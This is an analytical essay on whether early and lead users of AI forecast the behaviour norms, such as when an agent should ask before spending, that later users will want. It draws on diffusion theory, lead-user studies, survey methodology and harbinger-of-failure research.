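# Whether early intensive users of AI predict the norms later users will want

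## What early users are asked to predict, and how the forecast can fail

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can act for its user as well as answer questions, for example by sending an email, booking a flight or buying a pair of shoes. Every company that releases an agent has to decide whether it should ask the user before acting. Asking before every message and payment wears the user out, but if the agent never asks, it will sooner or later send or buy something the user would have stopped.

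Developers answer questions like this partly by studying their current users. Many of these users took up AI sooner than others will, use it for more hours or understand it better. A developer who builds these users' wishes into a model is predicting, often without saying so, that a much larger and more varied population will come to want the same thing.

Some people who regularly use AI agents do not trust them with spending. Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. The survey found that 68 percent used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, and 50 percent were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had requested. At least 18 percent of the sample must therefore have been both weekly users and uncomfortable. SEON benefits commercially from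 worry about fraud, and some respondents may have counted ordinary chatbots as agents, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

### How feedback reaches a model

The simplest feedback is a rating, such as a thumbs-up under an answer. A comparison asks a little more of people: they see two answers and pick the better one. Preference training adjusts a model so that it produces more of what people rated highly or chose. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The training sets the scores so that the difference between them predicts which answer people pick:

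P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen, and if A leads by two points, it is chosen about 88 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. In this standard form, each answer has the same score for everybody, and the formula has no term for who chose. If three quarters of the comparisons favour an agent that goes ahead without asking, training rewards going ahead, whether the choices came from a cross-section of the public or from a few thousand programmers.

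Feedback also reaches models through behaviour specifications, documents that a developer writes to set out how its models should act and then uses to train and test them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document, which contains hard rules that neither users nor developers can override and a larger set of defaults that apply until somebody asks for something else. OpenAI revises the Model Spec partly in response to feedback forms, public criticism and organised efforts to collect the public's views. Under the spec's guidance on side effects, models should prefer reversible actions, keep actions in proportion to the goal and avoid unpleasant surprises, while weighing all that against finishing the job quickly.

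OpenAI has addressed when an agent should ask before acting through both training and its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained its agent to seek confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests, the agent asked in 91 percent of the cases where it should have, though OpenAI thinks flaws in the test understated the rate. It asked in every case that involved a financial transaction. In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the revision also moved the control of side effects from rules that users cannot override to principles that they can override by explicit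 instruction. That may change little in practice, since users could already authorise a good deal. But part of the question is now what the default should be, and how well a default suits a population depends on how many people would want it changed.

Models appear to follow written rules closely. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Without explicit rules, equivalent wordings of the same question changed how often a model acted by as much as 52.5 percentage points, and every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Given explicit rules, the same models followed them almost perfectly. A developer who writes a rule about when to ask can therefore expect models to roughly follow it, so it matters whose wishes the rule reflects.

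### Early, heavy, expert and lead users

The standard account of how new products spread comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Rogers sorted people by when they adopt. The first 2.5 percent are innovators, the next 13.5 percent early adopters, the next 34 percent the early majority, the next 34 percent the late majority, and the last 16 percent laggards. The total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve over time. Those who adopt sooner tend to have more money, more schooling and more appetite for risk, while the late majority is sceptical and waits until most others have adopted. Because the categories are based on when people adopt, they do not imply that the early majority will want what the innovators wanted, and the differences in wealth and temperament are a reason to doubt it.

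AI use shows something like this curve. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) compared conversations with the company's model Claude in November 2025 and February 2026. The share about personal matters rose from 35 to 42 percent, partly because a wave of new sign-ups brought in more casual users. The longest-standing customers' requests included AI research, managing code repositories and revising manuscripts, while newer customers wanted haikus, sports scores and ideas for party food.

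People arguing about early feedback tend to confuse four kinds of users. An early user started using AI before most of its eventual users. A heavy user uses AI far more often than the typical user at the time. An expert user has professional knowledge of AI or tested skill in using it. A lead user, to use the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel's term, has a need before most of the market does and would gain a lot from a solution.

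Early, heavy, expert and lead users are different groups, though one programmer in San Francisco may belong to all four, which is probably why people confuse them. A retired teacher who opened a ChatGPT account the week it was released in 2022, and has asked it for a recipe about once a month since, is only an early user. An insurance clerk whose employer installed an assistant last month, and who now works in it seven hours a day, is a heavy user with no head start, training or unusual need. A lecturer in machine learning who avoided chatbots for years and still uses one only on Fridays is an expert user. Someone who manages the bills and letters of two parents with dementia needs an agent that can pay the gas company, ignore a scam and leave a record for the rest of the family to check. That person is a lead user, even if they came to AI late and use it little, because most households don't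 face this problem yet. Researchers have tested lead users' foresight mainly on products, where the task is to predict demand.

Expertise is also specific to the task. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated the user's expertise in each of about 400,000 coding sessions. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never written Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, occurred in 15 percent of novice sessions and 28 to 33 percent of sessions at intermediate level or above. But this expertise is skill at getting a job done, and it gives the accountant no special insight into whether other people will want their agents to ask before paying.

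Whether someone counts as an early user also depends on the kind of AI. Someone who was early to chatbots may be late to agents with access to a bank card, and a study that records only when people first tried AI will misclassify that person on questions about card access.

### A norm and a liked answer

A norm of model behaviour is a rule about how an AI system ought to behave, such as when it should refuse, ask permission or disagree. Agreeing with a norm is different from liking a particular answer, since a user may like the email an agent drafted and still object to the agent sending it.

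*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a shopping agent that has learned its user dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and finds a discounted pair with a wide toe that suits the user very well. Even perfect knowledge of the user's taste would not settle whether the agent may buy the shoes without asking. That also depends on factors such as how good the evidence about the product is, whether the user can return the shoes, how the price compares with the user's normal spending, and whether the "last pair" notice is credible.

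The gap also shows up in behaviour. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had US residents who worked outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Beforehand, 35 of the participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action. For spending money, 31 of the 35 chose "ask", and 31 also chose it for sending or publishing information. During the day, their rules led the agent to ask them about unrequested actions 199 times, and they approved 133. All 31 participants asked about an unrequested call to the airport agreed to it, and 19 of 31 agreed to buy a $25 lounge pass.

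The approvals are compatible with the rules, because a person who wants to be asked may still say yes. Someone who saw only the log of approvals, however, might conclude that these people like agents to take the initiative. If a developer trains a model on the approvals without recording that the agent asked first, the model learns that lounge passes are welcome but not that the user wanted a say. Approval rates also varied with the arrangement. Rule-writers approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about, while participants who had written no rules and had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of the same unrequested actions. This comparison is loose, since the rule-writers saw only the actions that their rules sent back to them, and approving an action cost no real money. It is still a reason to be cautious about inferring a norm from approvals.

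People seldom volunteer norms. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) gave 289 US adults short descriptions of everyday tasks and asked those open to automation how they would like an AI to do them. In 48 percent of the usable answers, people wanted the AI to carry out the task itself, and in 66 percent they wanted help or collaboration (an answer could count as both). Only 9 percent of answers explicitly reserved a right to review, veto or make the final decision. People who did not mention a veto may still have cared about one, since nobody asked them about it. Finding out what rule people endorse requires presenting the rule to them and saying whether it is a setting for their own agent or a default for everyone's.

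Users' answers also depend on when they are asked. The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, gives the example of a user who on reflection might regret sending an angry email. At the moment of sending, that user would rate an agent that sent it at once higher than one that paused. A week later, the same user might endorse a rule in favour of pausing. Ratings collected on the spot record only the first judgment, however well the raters represent the public.

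### Level, ranking and direction

If a developer asks early users about norms, their answers could be right about the later population in one respect and wrong in another. The invented figures below show the percentage of each group that prefers each of three rules for purchases.

| Rule for the agent | Early users now | Public now | Public later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always ask | 20 | 60 | 40 |
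| Ask above a limit the user sets | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Never ask | 30 | 10 | 15 |

The early users' preferences are a poor forecast of the level of support. The share of early users who favour never asking is twice that of the later public, and the share who favour always asking is half. Their preferences forecast the ranking better, with the spending limit correctly in first place but second and third place reversed. They also forecast the direction of change correctly for all three rules. Compared with the public now, early users favour always asking less and the other two rules more, and the public later moves the same way.

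Different decisions need different parts of the forecast. A company choosing a default that people can change needs to know only which option ranks first. A company planning a hard rule needs the level, meaning the share of people who favor the rule, because those who disagree can't opt out and it matters whether they are a tenth of the population or half. A company deciding which settings to start building for next year needs only the direction in which preferences are moving.

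Predicting the level is the strictest test. Correct levels for every option are enough to work out the ranking and, when compared with today's public figures, the direction of change. The levels can't be worked out from the ranking or the direction. Direction is the easiest to predict. When the only possibilities are up and down, a random guess is right half the time, so one correct prediction is little evidence of foresight.

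### Four sources of the gap

The difference between early users' support for a norm now and the whole population's support later has four possible sources.

The composition effect occurs because early and later users are different kinds of people. Age differences alone can make it large. In the SEON survey that Bacudo reports, 34 percent of Millennials were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, compared with 65 percent of Boomers. A developer whose feedback came mostly from Millennials would therefore hear about half as much objection as exists among Boomers.

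The experience effect arises because early and later users have different amounts of practice. People who have watched an agent handle two hundred small purchases correctly may stop wanting to confirm the next one, while people who have seen enough mistakes may want to confirm it more. The direction of the effect can also depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. Next year's newcomers will have less practice than today's early users, but in ten years the ordinary user may have far more.

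The circumstance effect comes from changes in the technology, its uses or the law, or from public events. Agents may become more reliable, a legislature may make banks liable for agents' errors, or a fraud may stay in the news for a month.

The influence effect occurs because early users help set the defaults and customs that later users encounter. If the first agents stop asking about small sums because their users found the questions tedious, later users may assume that agents normally work this way.

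In an invented example, 70 percent of early users support a norm that lets an agent complete purchases without asking each time, as long as they are below a limit set by the user.

| Step | What changes | Effect (points) | Support (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Early users today | | 70 |
| Composition | The mix of people becomes that of the later population | −25 | 45 |
| Experience | Practice falls to the later population's average | −5 | 40 |
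| Circumstance | A run of publicised frauds makes people wary | −10 | 30 |
| Influence | Most agents already work this way when later users arrive | +15 | 45 |

The forecast of 70 percent misses by 25 points, but it would have missed by 40 without the influence effect. Early users look like better forecasters than they were because their own earlier choices caused part of what they predicted.

In this example, an analyst who corrected the early users' answers only for composition would forecast 45 percent and be exactly right, because the other three effects happen to cancel out. Without the frauds, the same method would have been off by ten points. One accurate forecast is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster understood why opinion would move.

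The size of each effect can also depend on the order of the steps. In a hypothetical case with only composition and experience, practice might matter more to the kind of person who adopts early. Among early-type people, 70 percent of those with a lot of practice support the norm, compared with 60 percent of those with little. For later-type people the figures are 45 and 40. Support therefore falls 30 points between early-type people with a lot of practice and later-type people with little. If the mix of people changes first, composition accounts for 25 points of the fall and experience for 5. If the amount of practice changes first, composition accounts for 20 and experience for 10. When effects interact like this, there is no single true split, and with four effects there are 24 possible orders. Some analysts average over all the orders, a method that goes back to the game theorist Lloyd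 Shapley. Here the average would assign 22.5 points to composition and 7.5 to experience. It treats the effects evenly, but it is still a convention for dividing the interaction between them.

### Why a single survey cannot tell the effects apart

The obvious way to measure all this is to survey users today and compare veterans with newcomers. It fails for a reason of arithmetic. Write T for the time since a person adopted AI, P for the date of the survey and A for the date of adoption. Then

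T = P − A

Suppose that support for a norm follows straight lines:

support = constant + b·T + c·A + d·P

The coefficient b is what a year of practice adds. The coefficient c is how much support differs between people who adopted a year apart because they are different kinds of people, and d is what a year of outside events adds. Substituting P − A for T gives

support = constant + (c − b)·A + (b + d)·P

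In one survey P is the same for everybody, so the data can reveal only the difference c − b. Suppose respondents who adopted a year later are 6 points less willing to let an agent buy unasked. Practice could add 6 points a year, with the groups otherwise alike. Practice could also add nothing, with each year's newcomers being more cautious people. Or practice might add 10 points a year while newcomers are by temperament 4 points more willing. All three explanations fit the survey equally well, but they lead to different forecasts. Newcomers will catch up with the veterans if the gap comes from practice, but not if it comes from temperament.

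A second survey a year later, with fresh respondents, also gives b + d, which makes two equations for three unknowns. Adding any number to both b and c and subtracting it from d fits the data equally well. Demographers have long had the same problem in age-period-cohort analysis, where age equals the current year minus the year of birth. Only the straight-line part of each trend can't be determined. If support dropped suddenly in the same month among both veterans and newcomers, an analyst could reasonably attribute the drop to an event.

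Influence makes the problem worse because it has no separate coefficient. A default that spreads through the market raises support among everyone over time, so its effect is counted in d. If the default mostly shapes people whose first agent already had it, its effect is counted in c.

Current evidence on AI users has these limits. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 after further adjustment for model, type of use and country. Practice could explain the gap, but so could the sort of person who signs up early. Anthropic adds that its data omit people who joined a year ago, were disappointed and left. Even if the cause were certain, the result would be weak evidence about norms, because it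 measures whether conversations succeed.

The evidence on delegation is more relevant but no easier to interpret. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, after adjusting for how often they used language models, their self-reported knowledge of AI and their general attitude toward it. But people may have tried AI on a task because they already wanted to hand it over. The study also included only people with some experience of AI, so it left out later users who have yet to start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its coding agent have every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. The article attributes a broader rise in the agent's autonomy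 to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady improvement of the product, which in the terms used here mixes experience with circumstance.

### What a panel study adds

A panel study questions or observes the same people at two or more dates. If a person's answer changes between 2026 and 2027, their adoption date, upbringing, temperament and other fixed traits cannot explain the change. A panel can also show who stopped using AI between those dates and what they thought before they stopped. Researchers have begun to run panel studies of AI users.

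This leaves the sum b + d. Over a year, each member of the panel always gains both a year since adoption and a year of exposure to events. If support for unasked purchases rises by 4 points, practice alone may have added 4, or it may have added 10 while bad headlines subtracted 6. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a comparison group that lived through the same year without the practice. If support in that group fell by 6 points, practice added 10, provided the headlines would have moved both groups equally. That assumption is doubtful because people choose whether to use AI. Assigning access at random makes it much safer.

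Even a good panel with a comparison group does not provide everything the forecast needs. It measures how practice affects its members, and if they are mostly early users, the effect on later users may be smaller, as in the example where practice added 10 points for one kind of person and 5 for another, or it may be the opposite. Some members drop out, often those who like the product least, and repeated questioning can lead people to form opinions they would not otherwise have had. Influence is the hardest problem to detect, because if every agent on the market asks before it pays, the panel contains nobody who has lived with one that does not, and more interviews will not reveal how much of members' support for asking is habit.

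## Lead users: when people ahead of a trend foresee demand

Panel studies of AI users have barely begun, but innovation researchers have studied for about forty years whether a few current users can show what a whole market will want later. Most of this work builds on von Hippel's argument in *Lead Users* (1986).

Companies usually ask a cross-section of their market what it needs, but when a product is very new or the field is changing fast, most people lack the experience to give a useful answer. Von Hippel (1988), in *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, supports this claim with psychological experiments. In 1942, Abraham Luchins taught one group of people a three-jar formula for measuring out water, then set puzzles that could be solved with either the formula or a single subtraction. Eighty-one percent of the trained group kept using the formula, while nobody in the untrained group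 used it. Karl Duncker found that people who had just seen a paper clip holding papers together were much less likely to think of bending it into a hook. He called this functional fixedness, and later experimenters found that it weakens with time.

Judging an unfamiliar product is hard. To decide whether a new kind of computer would be useful, people have to work out which of their current tasks it would help with, imagine new tasks it would make possible, and compare it with other ways of doing those tasks. They may also fail to mention a feature because it has never occurred to them. Before Edwin Land invented the Polaroid camera, a survey comparing existing cameras could not have revealed the value of instant developing, because no camera had it. Von Hippel accepts that ordinary users judge well in slow-moving fields such as steel and cars, where new models resemble old ones, but in fast-moving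 fields their experience may be out of date before the product goes on sale.

New technology spreads slowly, so some people live with its effects before others do. The economist Edwin Mansfield examined 12 major industrial innovations and found that nine took more than 20 years to reach all the major firms in their industries. People at the front of such a trend are as limited by their experience as anyone else, but their experience includes something that most of the market has yet to encounter.

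Economists have found that firms invest more in an innovation when they expect to gain more from it. People with a lot to gain will often try to build a solution themselves, so a researcher who finds them can learn what might work as well as what people need.

Von Hippel's two conditions for a lead user, an early need and a large gain from a solution, come from these last two steps. A person can meet one condition without the other. *Finding commercially attractive user innovations* (Franke, von Hippel and Schreier, 2005) gives the example of the film studio Pixar and a hobbyist animator. Both may need video-editing tools that don't exist yet, but Pixar would gain far more from having them.

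Heavy use doesn't by itself satisfy either condition. Someone who spends eight hours a day on the same spreadsheet may have ordinary needs and be content with the software. If Duncker was right, those hours could even make it harder to imagine an alternative. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) describes a study by Franke and Shah of 197 members of four German sports communities, including canyoners and glider pilots. About a third had invented or modified equipment. These inventors practised their sport 72 days a year on average and the others 69, which was not a statistically significant difference, but the inventors scored significantly higher on both lead-user characteristics. Nearly everyone in the sample was keen, so the study doesn't show how enthusiasts compare with people who take up a sport on holiday.

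### The circuit-board study

In *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* (1986, published in *Management Science* in 1988), Urban and von Hippel turned the argument into a four-step method. The researcher identifies an important trend, finds users who are ahead on it and would gain from a solution, develops a product concept with them, and tests the concept on ordinary users. Urban and von Hippel tried the method on software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the chips in electronic products.

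To find the trend, the researchers telephoned the managers of design groups at several firms and asked who their best engineer was. Those engineers said the trend was toward denser boards, with more components on each, which made products cheaper, smaller and faster. Then, in 1985, the researchers contacted about 178 people who used the software or supervised or supported its use, and 136 completed a questionnaire. The questions covered how dense their boards were, when their firm had adopted design software, how innovative the firm was, how satisfied they were with existing products, and whether they had built their own system.

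A cluster analysis, which groups respondents with similar answers, identified 38 lead users and 98 others. The lead users' boards had an average of 7.1 layers of wiring, compared with 4.0 for the others. Their firms had adopted design software seven years earlier, and they were less satisfied with the systems they could buy. Of the lead users, 87 percent had built their own system, compared with 1 percent of the others. Franke and colleagues later give the higher figure as 82 percent and count modified systems too. Suppliers had told the researchers that users would rarely build their own systems because of the cost, but one firm had put more than 25 person-years into doing so.

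The contrast between 87 percent and 1 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the analysis formed the groups partly by whether a firm had built its own system, and that answer separated them more than any other. The result shows that the builders also tended to be ahead on density and unhappy with commercial products, but not that anyone could have identified them from their other answers.

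For the third step, Urban and von Hippel brought together experts from five lead-user firms, including Raytheon, Honeywell and Bell Labs, and had them specify the best system that current technology allowed. To keep the design realistic, the researchers permitted only features that at least one of the firms had already put into practice. The system the group specified would design boards of up to 20 layers, simulate their electrical, mechanical and thermal behavior, and send the finished designs to the machines that would make them.

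Urban and von Hippel wrote that lead users' needs are typically not quite the same as those of the later market, so they tested whether other users would want this system. They sent a second questionnaire to 173 of the original 178 people, leaving out the five firms that had produced the concept. Respondents compared the concept with their own current system, the best commercial system and a system for laying out curved boards. One lead user had built the curved-board system, and the researchers expected most people to have no use for it. If respondents rated it as highly as the main concept, that would suggest they were approving of anything new. The researchers labelled the three new systems only J, K and L. They received 71 usable replies.

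| System | First choice, all (%) | First choice, lead users (%) | First choice, others (%) | Average chance of buying, all (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead users' concept | 78.6 | 92.3 | 80.5 | 51.7 |
| Respondent's current system | 9.8 | 7.7 | 11.1 | Not asked |
| Curved-board system | 6.5 | 0 | 5.6 | 26.0 |
| Best commercial system | 4.9 | 0 | 2.8 | 20.0 |

The breakdown by group covers only 60 people, 17 of them lead users, which is presumably why support for the concept is higher in both groups than overall. The chances of buying assume that each system costs $150,000. People still preferred the lead users' concept to the best commercial system when the concept cost twice as much.

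The lead users correctly predicted the ordinary users' first choice but overstated its support by about 12 points. That accuracy would be good enough for choosing a default that people can change, but less adequate for setting a fixed rule. Lead users and ordinary users also judged the systems on the same five qualities, such as power and ease of use, and gave them similar weight, although the sample was so small that moderate differences could have gone undetected.

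One weakness of the study is its low response rate. If everyone who sent no usable reply had preferred something else, support would have been only about 32 percent. That is unlikely, since late repliers chose the concept almost as often as early ones. Urban and von Hippel also didn't compare the concept with one developed by ordinary users, so the study can't show that lead users design better products than other people would.

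More importantly for forecasting, the study measured stated preferences at a single date. The ordinary respondents were less advanced than the lead users, but they already worked with design software, and in 1985 they wanted what the lead users wanted once they read a description of it. Nobody surveyed the firms that had adopted the software by 1990.

### Pipe hangers, new product lines and kites

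Herstatt and von Hippel (1991), in *Developing New Product Concepts Via the Lead User Method*, applied the same steps to pipe hangers, the metal supports that fix pipes to walls and ceilings. The sponsor was Hilti, a maker of construction equipment. Experts said that installers increasingly needed hangers that were simpler to assemble, because education levels in the trade were falling in many countries. They also said that safety rules were getting stricter. Researchers then interviewed people at 74 installation firms and identified 22 lead users. Twelve of them spent three days designing a new hanger system with Hilti's staff. Two other lead users, who had patented their own hangers, chose not to take part.

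Hilti thought the design so valuable that it refused to show it to a random sample of customers. Instead it approached 12 ordinary users who had long, close relationships with the company and could keep a secret. Ten preferred the new system to anything on the market, and nine of those ten said they would buy it at a price about 20 percent above that of existing systems. This too is stated preference, and it comes from friendly customers. Even if the 12 had been chosen at random, ten in favour would be compatible with support among all customers of anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent. Von Hippel (2005), in *Application*, reports that the product line later became a major commercial success, but gives no sales figures.

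In a study that von Hippel summarises, Lilien and colleagues (2002) compared product ideas at 3M, the American manufacturer of Scotch Tape. Five ideas came from lead-user projects and 42 from the company's usual methods, and the same five divisions had funded all 47. The lead-user ideas had average projected sales of $146 million in their fifth year, about eight times the $18 million projected for the others. All five were the basis for major new product lines, compared with one of the 42.

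These sales figures are managers' forecasts. The researchers reduced all of them by 25 percent because 3M's forecasts had erred in the past, but this leaves the ratio of eight to one unchanged, so it can't correct for any extra optimism about lead-user ideas. 3M also did not assign projects to methods at random, although the researchers looked for differences in the teams' skills and motivation and found none. Two of the researchers had a stake in the method. Von Hippel invented it, and Mary Sonnack, a scientist at 3M, had helped turn part of it into a company procedure. Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016) observed in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method* that many researchers had cited the study but none seemed to have reviewed it thoroughly.

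3M's teams had also searched outside their own markets, in fields where a similar need was more extreme. Von Hippel's example is the antilock brake, which engineers developed for aircraft before carmakers adopted it. An airliner has to lose far more energy than a car when it brakes, and sand can't be spread on the runway for grip because it would damage the engines. The 3M results may be due as much to this wider search as to lead users' foresight about their own market.

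Franke and colleagues tested the two parts of the definition separately in kite surfing, where a large kite pulls a rider on a board. The sport was moving towards more radical jumps, so they measured how far ahead people were by the difficulty, height and duration of their jumps. Of 456 people who returned a questionnaire, 88 described a clear idea for new equipment. Six kite equipment professionals then rated the ideas.

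Riders who were further ahead of the trend and riders who expected to benefit more from new equipment were both more likely to have had an idea, but the experts gave higher ratings only to the ideas of those further ahead. In a statistical model of 79 of these innovators, each one-unit increase on the scale for being ahead multiplied the odds that at least four of the six experts would pick an idea as outstanding by about 3.9 (e^1.37). For expected benefit, the multiplier was about 0.99 (e^−0.007), practically no effect. Wanting a solution badly seems to make people more inventive, but it doesn't seem to predict whether others will want what they invent.

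The outcome was a rating by six experts, who disagreed a lot. Their agreement on which ideas were outstanding was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All six were kite surfers, so they may also have shared the tastes of the best riders, and nobody asked beginners what they would buy.

### Advanced users and existing customers

Some evidence appears to contradict the theory. *Company user collaboration for discontinuous idea impulses* (Hewing and Hölzle) describes an experiment by Kristensson and colleagues (2004) that compared ideas for mobile phone services. Ordinary users' ideas scored higher for novelty and creativity than those of professional developers or advanced users. This may seem a reason not to rely on advanced users to predict future demand.

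But Kristensson and colleagues classed users as advanced because they had studied programming. A programming student may have no unusual need for a phone service and little to gain from a new one, while a district nurse who travels between appointments all day may have an unusual need and much to gain. The scores also measured originality, and an original idea may be one nobody wants. Schweitzer, Gassmann and Rau (2014), in *Lessons from ideation*, found in a smart-home experiment with 93 users that their contributions depended partly on their knowledge of the field, which is another reason not to treat "advanced" as a single quality.

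This reply is fair, but defenders of the theory could misuse it by deciding who was a lead user only after seeing whose ideas succeeded. No result could then count against the theory. To prevent this, researchers have to name the trend and pick the lead users before they see the ideas, as Urban and von Hippel did.

Clayton Christensen, who studied why successful firms miss disruptive technologies, raised a different objection. He argued that customers steer their suppliers towards better versions of existing products. Von Hippel largely agrees, since customers have little reason to request something that would undermine their supplier's business, but he replies that lead users often aren't customers. For example, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web to meet a need he had while working at the physics laboratory CERN, and he would not have been on any software company's customer list.

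An AI company that studies its subscribers' ratings is therefore listening to customers and would have to look for lead users separately. 3M's teams looked for them by asking each knowledgeable person they found to name someone more expert. *Quick identification of lead user innovations via semantic analysis of web postings* (2019) describes a cheaper method, in which one or two people search online posts by meaning and find a sample of commercially valuable innovations in about a week.

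### Which AI norms fit the method

The method depends on a real trend, a need that others will share, and a check on ordinary users. Board density had been rising for years, and engineers could explain why it would keep rising. It is harder to tell whether others will share a need. Von Hippel describes a survey of 102 Australian libraries, 26 percent of which had modified their computerised catalogues. Nine had added or customised a web interface, and those that added internet searching did so before their suppliers offered it. Another library had added directions for finding books because its collection was spread over several buildings. Many other libraries probably needed a web interface too, since nine had independently worked on one, but the directions may have been useful only to libraries with a similar layout.

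Norms about delegated authority seem to fit the lead-user pattern best. People are handing agents longer and more consequential tasks, and someone who uses an agent to manage two parents' bills may already need what many households will need later, such as a limit for each payee and a quick way to withdraw permission. That person might give the agent a prepaid card with $200 on it, or have a second agent check the first one's payments. These makeshift arrangements resemble the design software that firms built for themselves, and a developer could look for them.

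It would still be important to check whether ordinary users want the rules that lead users prefer. Ordinary users could easily reject them, since most of the rule-writers in Yan's study wanted an agent to ask before spending money. A test modelled on the circuit-board study would describe several rules without revealing their sources, including today's default and a specialised rule that few people should want. Respondents who liked the specialised rule would probably approve of any rule.

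Programmers who supervise several coding agents at once fit the description of lead users less well. They already know how tiresome constant requests for approval are, and other people may find out as agents spread. The programmers' solution is to let the agent go ahead and fix mistakes afterwards, since they can usually undo its edits. Office workers may come to share the need for fewer interruptions but still reject this solution, because an agent can also do things that can't be undone, such as sending a rude email to a landlord.

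For many norms about refusal, it is hard to name a trend. A novelist may want a model to write graphic violence, and a parent may want it to decline. Nothing suggests that the parent will come to share the novelist's preference in a few years, so learning more about the novelist won't help predict what the parent will want. Norms about disagreement may follow a trend in some cases. How bluntly a model should criticise a poem is mostly a matter of taste, but if more people start to rely on AI for medical or financial decisions, flattery will do them more harm, and those who already rely on it that way may be ahead of the trend.

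The lead-user approach is least suited to norms that protect people other than the user. Suppose an AI agent telephones restaurants, and we want to know whether it should have to say that it is an AI. Its user may benefit if it stays silent, while the person who answers the phone is worse off. Lead users develop things for themselves, so studying them would miss the restaurant staff, as would a survey of ordinary users. Urban and von Hippel faced a milder version of this problem when they interviewed only the engineers who dominated decisions about design software. They warned that the demand they had found might not be real if others with a say in the purchase used different criteria.

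If lead users like a rule and ordinary users don't, the rule may be too unfamiliar, or it may suit only lead users. Urban and von Hippel suggest ways to tell which. It is a good sign if ordinary users judge by the same criteria as lead users, or if support rises steadily with knowledge of the subject. It is a bad sign if lead users are split into camps, or if support comes mainly from one kind of lead user. For a rule about payments, a developer could check whether support is as strong among carers and small shopkeepers as among programmers. Support that rises with knowledge is weaker evidence than it seems, because the more knowledgeable groups may be made up of different kinds of people. Enthusiasm can even be a sign of failure, since some customers, known as harbingers of failure, tend to buy new products that go on to fail.

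## When early buyers give the wrong signal

Whether strong early sales are a good sign for a new product depends on who is buying. Suppose a shop has 100 customers with ordinary tastes and 100 with unusual tastes. In its first month, a product with broad appeal sells to 10 ordinary customers and 5 unusual ones, while a product with narrow appeal sells to 2 ordinary customers and 13 unusual ones. Both sell 15 units, so the manager can't tell them apart by total sales. But an unusual customer is 2.6 times as likely to buy the narrow product as the broad one, so each sale to an unusual customer is a reason to think that few other people will want the product.

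The warning holds only if the unusual customers prefer different products from everyone else. If they bought more of everything, you couldn't tell from their purchases how widely a product appealed.

### Shoppers who keep buying flops

In *Harbingers of Failure* (2015), Anderson, Lin and colleagues looked for such customers in the records of a large chain of US convenience stores. The loyalty card data covered over ten million transactions by 127,925 customers between November 2003 and November 2005. Weekly sales records from 111 stores, running until October 2009, showed how long each product lasted. The researchers counted a new product as a failure if its last sale came less than three years after its introduction. By that rule, 60 percent of 8,809 new products failed, although all had passed the retailer's initial market tests. Because shelf space is limited, keeping a failed product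 for a year cost the retailer about half the annual profit of an average existing product in the same category.

The researchers classified customers on one set of products and tested them on another. The first set contained 5,037 products introduced between November 2003 and July 2004. For each customer who had bought at least two of them, the researchers calculated

flop affinity = failed new products bought / all new products bought

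They then sorted these customers, about 29,000 people, into four groups. The second set contained just over 2,900 products introduced during the following year. The researchers tested whether each group's purchases in a product's first 15 weeks predicted its survival. They left out products that came in several flavours or colours, because a strawberry yogurt in the first set and a raspberry one in the second might have failed together and created a false link.

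The table gives the estimated change in a product's chance of survival, in percentage points, for each additional early sale. The last column also adjusts for details such as price, discounts and product category. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero by more than chance would readily explain.

| Buyer | Sales alone | With product details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, if the model ignores who buys | +0.11* | +0.25* |
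| Flop affinity up to 25% | +1.13* | +0.56 |
| 25 to 50% | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| 50 to 67% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Over 67% | −2.58* | −1.65* |
| Unclassified (bought fewer than two new products) | +1.14* | +0.98* |

Anderson and colleagues call the customers in the two groups with the highest flop affinity "harbingers of failure." When harbingers' share of early sales rose from 25 to 50 percent, with total early sales held at the average, a product's estimated chance of survival fell by about 31 percent. The researchers also calculate that if half of all sales go to the group with the highest flop affinity, the chance of survival falls from 39.5 percent with no sales to 0.7 percent with 100 sales. The 0.7 percent figure is an extrapolation, because the average new product in the data had only about 50 recorded purchases in its first year.

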